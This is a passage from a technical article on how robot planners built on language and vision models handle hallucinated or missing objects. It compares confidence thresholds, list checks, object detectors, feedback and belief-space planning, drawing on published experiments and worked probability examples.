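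Both tests used information that a working robot wouldn't have. The halfway point depended on when a successful attempt would finish, and the researchers chose the riskiest 10% after recording complete attempts. More help also didn't always raise the success rate, which was only 92.0% when the expert took over in 30% of attempts.

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on task variants from *LIBERO-PRO*, with changes to the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself. They recalibrated the method for each set of variants. The tests didn't include the case where the salad dressing is gone and the robot closes its gripper on air.

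VLAConf might catch that case, because a table without the bottle looks different from the demonstrations and an empty gripper closes further than one holding a bottle. But a missing object doesn't always leave the gripper empty. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of six action models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 attempts. A gripper closed around the wrong object may give normal readings, and so may one that releases knives into a cabinet.

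### New evidence or the same belief

A text-only planner can receive identical inputs whether a dishwasher entry is true or false, and retraining cannot make it score identical inputs differently. The methods above differ in whether they add information to those inputs before the robot acts.

| Method | What determines the score in use | New evidence about the scene? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision score | The planner's judgement of its own plan | No |
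| Blind-image probe | The model's internal state for the current image | No |
| Semantic perturbation and VL-Calibration | The model's stated confidence | No |
| INSIGHT | Uncertainty about each movement | Only as new camera images affect the movements |
| VLAConf | Current images and robot readings | Yes, once the robot is moving |
| Second look | A new picture | Yes, if the first picture seems doubtful |

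A method marked "no" in the table can still be useful. A planner that receives images may already have the evidence it needs but give it too little weight. A better score can help in that case, as it did with the missing traffic light, but not if the evidence never reached the planner.

A second look can change this. Suppose that 19 out of 20 dishwasher entries are correct, so the odds that there is a dishwasher are 19 to 1. The robot moves closer and sees no control panel, a view that is 20 times as likely with a cabinet as with a dishwasher:

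19 × 1/20 = 0.95

The probability that the kitchen has a dishwasher falls from 95% to about 49%. In a kitchen with a dishwasher, the same move would probably reveal the control panel and raise the probability. The numbers are invented, but they show how a new view can distinguish two kitchens with the same scene description. Another photo from the same position would help much less, because the detector would probably repeat its mistake.

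New views can also be misleading. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot combined several views of a scene and could decline to fetch an object. It correctly declined in all five trials where the object was absent, but it also declined in all five where the object was present and the researchers simulated a failure to get a useful view. These trials don't show that the robot could distinguish an absent object from one it had failed to see.

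In the method from Bhatt and colleagues, the robot looks again only if its perception score is low. If it mislabels a cabinet as a dishwasher with a score of 0.97, it doesn't collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. To catch confident errors, it would have to check the objects in a plan even when the scores are high. The planner in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar when it rejects any step involving a carrot that it can't match to an object in the scene.

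## Which errors need a separate check against the scene

A grounding check tests whether the objects in a plan are in the scene, regardless of the planner's confidence. The least demanding version is a text search that flags any object missing from the scene description. Other versions search the camera image for the object, take a new picture, or send the robot to look. These checks fail in different ways, and none can determine which of two bowls the person wants.

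### Multiplying confidence by feasibility

LAP, the method from Mullen and Manocha, keeps KnowNo's multiple-choice question but multiplies each option's confidence by a feasibility score between 0 and 1:

new score = confidence × feasibility

The rule for asking stays the same. Mullen and Manocha tested three ways to compute feasibility.

One is a list check:

feasibility = 1 if every object in the option is in the scene description, otherwise 0

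Another uses an image detector. The software passes the names of the option's n objects to the detector and averages the probabilities that it returns:

feasibility = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the detector places an object where the scene description already has another one, the option's feasibility drops to 0. Such an overlap usually means the option contains an invented object.

The last is a follow-up question to a language model. The prompt contains the object list, the option, and the question "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" Feasibility is the probability of "True", rescaled so that "True" and "False" add up to 1. One sample answer is "False" for putting a metal bowl in the microwave, so this score also covers safety.

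These formulas come from the 2024 version. Mullen and Manocha (2025) published a revised version, *LBAP*, at a robotics conference. They now describe the calculation as Bayesian inference that accounts for both the scene and general world knowledge. Their main result is the same, with over 33% fewer requests for help at a success rate of 70%.

### The dishwasher with a list check

In the earlier example, the planner gave the missing dishwasher a score of 0.94 and the robot acted without asking. With a correct scene description, the list check changes the scores as follows:

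| Option | Confidence | Feasibility | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the knives in the dishwasher | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the knives in the drawer | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| The other two options together | 0.01 | 0 or 1 | at most 0.01 |

"An option not listed here" names no objects, so it passes automatically. No option reaches the 0.30 threshold, so the prediction set is empty and the robot asks for help.

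But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.025, the drawer would be the only option left, and the robot would put the knives there without asking. Mullen and Manocha tested thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.7, so one this low is possible. A safer rule would be to stop whenever the check removes the planner's top option, whatever the other scores are.

The detector version has a different weakness, which is that it averages the detection probabilities, so a clearly visible object can offset a missing one. Suppose the detector gives the knives 0.95 and the dishwasher 0.10. The average is 0.525, and the new score is 0.94 × 0.525, or about 0.49, so the dishwasher option still passes. Using the lowest probability instead of the average would reduce the score to 0.094, and the robot would ask for help.

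### How much of LAP's gain comes from hallucinated objects?

Mullen and Manocha tested LAP on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with a wheeled robot that had no arm, so a person put the chosen object into its basket. At a success rate of 70%, the robot asked for help in 42% of tasks when LAP combined the list check with the follow-up question, compared with 63% with KnowNo. In the simulation with blocks and bowls, the list check alone reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%.

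Neither result shows how often LAP caught a confidently hallucinated object. The tasks come from KnowNo, and their objects were chosen to suit the requests. Mullen and Manocha also noticed an improvement on tasks with a safety hazard and attribute it to the follow-up question. They credit the list check with removing many hallucinated objects and destinations from the options, but they don't measure the two effects separately.

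The help rate also leaves out the dishwasher case. The rule sends an empty prediction set to the person, but the help rate counts only sets with more than one option. Because feasibility can't exceed 1, LAP can't add options to a prediction set at a fixed threshold, so the measured help rate can only fall or stay the same. A new question about the missing dishwasher wouldn't be counted.

The measured reduction therefore comes from questions that the robot no longer asks. Suppose the counter holds a can of Coke, and the planner splits its confidence between the Coke and a Pepsi that isn't there. With KnowNo, the robot asks which one the person wants. The list check removes the Pepsi, so the robot picks up the Coke without asking. The hallucinated Pepsi was already causing a question before the check was added.

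In four of the 20 scenes LLaVA described, a list check couldn't catch the hallucinated objects because they were on the list. Mullen and Manocha report that the image detector was very useful for screening them out, but don't say how many it removed. The list check worked better in the other scenes.

An outside test by Ivanova and colleagues was much less favourable. They ran both methods on the kitchen tasks in AmbiK and measured how well the prediction sets covered what the person might mean. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo scored 0.28 on unambiguous tasks and between 0.06 and 0.16 on the three types of ambiguous ones. LAP scored 0.02 or less on all four task types. When they repeated KnowNo's original kitchen experiment, the success rate was 79% instead of 87% and the help rate was almost unchanged, so a general fault in their set-up seems unlikely. LAP may have scored low because the multiplication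 also lowers the weight of correct options, for example when the plan and the list use different names for an object.

### Telling the planner what is missing

Software could also return the result of a check to the planner so it can correct its own plan. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this with three small language models in VirtualHome. For general feedback, they told the model that its response was "inconsistent with the scene information" and asked for a new one. For specific feedback, they listed the invented objects and told the model that the scene didn't contain them. The table shows the share of missing objects that the models used.

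| Model | Situation | No feedback | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Needed object removed | 36.6% | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| | Unrelated scene | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Needed object removed | 46.6% | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| | Unrelated scene | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 14B | Needed object removed | 47.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| | Unrelated scene | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

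General feedback helped only a little. Specific feedback removed more than half of the errors when a needed object was missing. In an unrelated scene, however, the models still used a quarter to two fifths of the missing objects just after receiving a message that those objects weren't there.

The models dropped an object much more readily when the task didn't depend on it. If the instruction mentioned an absent object only in passing, specific feedback reduced the models' use of it from 61–81% to 0–5%. A planner might therefore stop mentioning a printer it only has to avoid, but keep using a dishwasher the task requires.

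Specific feedback requires software that can already identify the missing objects. That software can block the step itself, as LAP does by setting the score to 0, instead of relying on the planner to correct it. Blocking also works if the planner proposes the dishwasher again. Neither feedback nor blocking ensures a sensible next plan, since a planner without a washing machine may still turn on the shower.

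All three models are small, and larger ones may respond better to feedback.

### Synonyms and objects out of view

A list check can flag objects that are in the scene. When Chakraborty and colleagues put synonyms in the VirtualHome scene descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still used the original names for 36.6% of the renamed objects, and GPT-4o did so for 27.0%. Those rates aren't far below those for missing objects, so a check that requires identical names would have flagged real objects almost as often as missing ones.

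Software can allow for synonyms, but a loose match can accept the wrong object. A rule that accepts "washer" as a washing machine might also accept it as a dishwasher.

Objects out of view cause false alarms too. Many traditional planners use the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. A bowl inside a closed cabinet then doesn't exist as far as the check is concerned, so it would reject a sensible plan to open the cabinet and get the bowl.

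False alarms can outnumber real ones. As an invented example, suppose people make 1,000 requests, each involving one object, and in 20 of them the object isn't in the home. The list check flags all 20. In the other 980, the object is in the home, but if the robot hasn't yet seen it in 10% of those cases, the check flags another 98. Only about one alarm in six is then real, so a robot should usually look for an unlisted object before it bothers the person.

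*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) allows a plan to include objects that the robot hasn't observed, but treats them as hypotheses. The plan includes actions to test each hypothesis, and a language model checks whether the robot's observations confirm or refute it. Such a planner could assume there is a dishwasher and send the robot to look for it, but the robot would have to find it before loading the knives.

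### Detectors with the planner's bias

If a cabinet is listed as a dishwasher, the false entry passes every check against the list, so the robot needs evidence from the image to catch the error. A detector can supply that evidence, provided it doesn't make the same mistake as the perception module.

*DASH* (2025) used the detector OWLv2 to check whether objects were present in photographs. It gave the detector the object's name and used the highest confidence from any part of the image. A manual review found that this generally worked well and that most of the errors came from a few kinds of object. A detector with good average accuracy may therefore still be unreliable for a particular object, such as a dishwasher. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that another detector, OmDet, often reported objects that weren't in the picture.

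The same paper found that requiring two detectors to agree reduces such false positives. The benefit depends on how similar their errors are. If each detector reports a dishwasher in 10% of kitchens without one, and their errors are independent, both do so in only 1% of those kitchens. If both make the mistake in the same kitchens, for example because they confuse a certain kind of cabinet with a dishwasher, the rate stays at 10%.

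Detectors and planners can plausibly make the same errors because they can learn from similar collections of pictures. According to *Stranger Things* (2026), developers haven't trained or evaluated open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO, or vision-language models with shortcuts in mind where a model relies on objects that usually appear together.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) gives direct evidence of the problem in vision-language models. It tested models on objects that were present, absent objects picked at random, and absent objects that fitted the scene. The models were accurate on the first two groups but less so on the third. The test may understate the problem because it used the detector Grounding DINO to help decide which objects were absent. If the detector wrongly found an object, that object could drop out of the absent set.

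Rewording the question doesn't necessarily help. *ORIC* (2025) examined 300 errors about whether an object was present, 100 each from GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-9B. The models made each of these errors under all four prompts tested. In 23 to 25 cases per model, the scene as a whole created the wrong expectation. In another 14 to 19, the cause was an object that often appears with the visible ones. A further 8 to 11 involved a nearly complete set with one item missing. For example, a sink, a drying rack and detergent might suggest a dishwasher.

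A separate model can also review a whole plan. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a verifier receives the list of objects, the plan and the image the planner used. It rejects plans that name unlisted objects or contradict the image, and it can return "ambiguous" if something blocks the view or the resolution is too low. Because both models receive the same image, the verifier adds a second judgement but no new evidence.

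### Checks before and after an action

Some systems repeat their checks as the robot works. *PLanAR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to put three pieces of fruit into a bowl. A person took the second piece out of the gripper and returned it to the table. Two planners without checks carried on as though the robot were still holding it. PLanAR is designed to detect the change by comparing the expected result of each step with the scene, and then to make a new plan.

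In simulations for *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, checks before and after each action both improved performance, but checks afterwards helped more. This is partly because the simulations made grasping and cutting fail half the time, and a robot can detect such failures only after they happen.

The robot can discover that a dishwasher is missing before it acts. A check afterwards might reveal that the knives are in a cabinet, but by then the robot has already put them there. Checking beforehand matters more for steps that could cause damage.

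### Planning for several possible scenes

A planner can prepare for several possible scene descriptions instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) introduced a method called RoVLaP that does this by keeping a probability for each relevant fact, such as whether the robot is holding a book.

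For every new image, the software asks a vision-language model about each fact and reads the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "null". "Null" means that the image doesn't contain enough evidence. If this is the most likely answer, the software sets p, the probability from the image, to 0.5. Otherwise it rescales the other two answers to add up to 1 and uses the share for "true". It then updates its belief:

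new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5, the odds don't change. If they start at 1 to 1 and two images each give a probability of 0.8, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

RoVLaP combines the facts into complete scenes and calculates how likely each one is. It selects scenes, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold the user chooses. A conventional planning program, rather than a language model, then looks for a plan that works in all the selected scenes.

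Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and a bowl has a 0.70 probability of being on the counter and a 0.30 probability of being inside a cabinet. The planner has to allow for both locations. But if the probability for the counter is 0.95, that location reaches the threshold alone and the planner ignores the cabinet. High confidence can therefore hide an error here too, as it does when only one option passes KnowNo's threshold.

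Azran and colleagues prove that the true scene is among the selected ones if the total error across all facts is below the threshold:

sum over all facts of |belief − truth| < threshold

Here "truth" is 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. Ten facts that are each off by 0.05 have a total error of 0.50, which is within the threshold of 0.90. A single hallucinated dishwasher with a belief of 0.97 is off by 0.97, which exceeds it. If the other facts are certain, the scene with the dishwasher has a probability of 0.97, so the planner leaves out the true scene.

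They also prove that repeated observations of an unchanged scene eventually lead to a plan that works, under two assumptions. The first, which they call weak calibration, is that the vision-language model favours the correct answer by at least some fixed margin whenever a fact is visible. The second is that every fact is visible in some minimum share of the observations.

When the model mistakes a cabinet for a dishwasher, it violates weak calibration, and more pictures then make the error worse. If each picture gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.8, five pictures raise the odds from even to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. The update treats the pictures as independent evidence even if they all show the same misleading cabinet door.

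The experiments used GPT-4.1 in a simulated home, where the robot had one camera and could see only part of the rooms. The table compares success rates for a model that writes plans directly, a model whose yes-or-no answers about the scene go to a planning program, and RoVLaP.

| Tasks | Model writes the plan | Yes-or-no facts | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
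| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The differences are large, but the percentages could come from as few as 15, 14 and 9 trials. In one task, a bowl was hidden in a closed cabinet. The model that wrote its own plans tried to grasp the bowl directly, while RoVLaP opened the cabinet first. In another, a radio appeared behind the gripper and the model reported that the robot was holding a book. RoVLaP chose a plan that worked whether or not that was true.

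The bowl and the book existed in these tasks, but their locations were uncertain. If one of the selected scenes has no dishwasher, no plan to put the knives in the dishwasher can work in all of them. Azran and colleagues let the user adjust the threshold when the program finds no plan. Lowering it could remove the scene without a dishwasher, and the program would then find a plan by ignoring the possibility that there is no dishwasher. Asking the person or going to look would be safer, but Azran and colleagues leave planned information gathering for future work.

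Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, did include such actions. Their planner, BKLVA, marks each fact as true, false or unknown, and it can open a drawer or look into a cup to find out whether an unknown one is true. They tested it in a simulated environment built from real photographs, with ten runs per task. It succeeded in 80% of runs when the robot had to find and remove objects from a drawer, while the best alternative succeeded in 10%. When the robot had to weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones, BKLVA succeeded in 70% of runs and the alternatives in none.

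BKLVA looks for information only about facts it marks as unknown. When planning, it assumes that perception is accurate, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. If the vision-language model confidently reports a dishwasher, nothing prompts the planner to check that it exists. The planner can discover objects by opening a drawer, but it doesn't search for an object it hasn't observed.

### Errors and safeguards

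The table compares four safeguards: the help trigger, a list check, a fresh look at the image, and exploration, in which the robot moves around and opens things. E marks entries supported by an experiment, and A marks entries based on an argument about how the safeguard works.

| Error | Help trigger | List check | Fresh look | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent, such as two bowls | Often catches it (E) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
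| Unstated preference | Often catches it (E) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Absent object named by the user | Sometimes (A) | Yes, if the list is complete (E) | Often, but less reliably for expected objects (E) | Mixed results (E) |
| Object added by the planner | Sometimes (A) | Yes, if the list is complete (E) | Often, but less reliably for expected objects (E) | Probably (A) |
| Falsely listed object | No, if the planner receives only text (A) | No (A) | Sometimes (E) | Probably, from close up (A) |
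| Real object out of view | Only by chance (A) | Raises a false alarm (A) | Only if the new view shows it (E) | Often finds it (E) |
| Misuse of a real object | Sometimes (E) | No (E) | No, if it checks only for presence (A) | No (A) |

Some experimental entries need qualification. Chakraborty and colleagues measured hallucination with what is itself a list check, run on descriptions known to be correct. Most evidence about fresh looks at expected objects comes from photographs rather than robots, while for falsely listed objects it comes from the four LLaVA scenes.

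The mixed results for exploration come from different systems, and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better than an older exploring robot. No experiment has compared all four safeguards on the same tasks.

Checking whether an object is on the list takes almost no computation, so a robot could do it before every step. If the object isn't listed, the robot could look for it and ask the person only if it still can't find it. A false entry would never trigger that search, so to catch one, the robot has to look again at objects that are on the list, at least before steps where a mistake could cause damage, such as letting go of a handful of knives.
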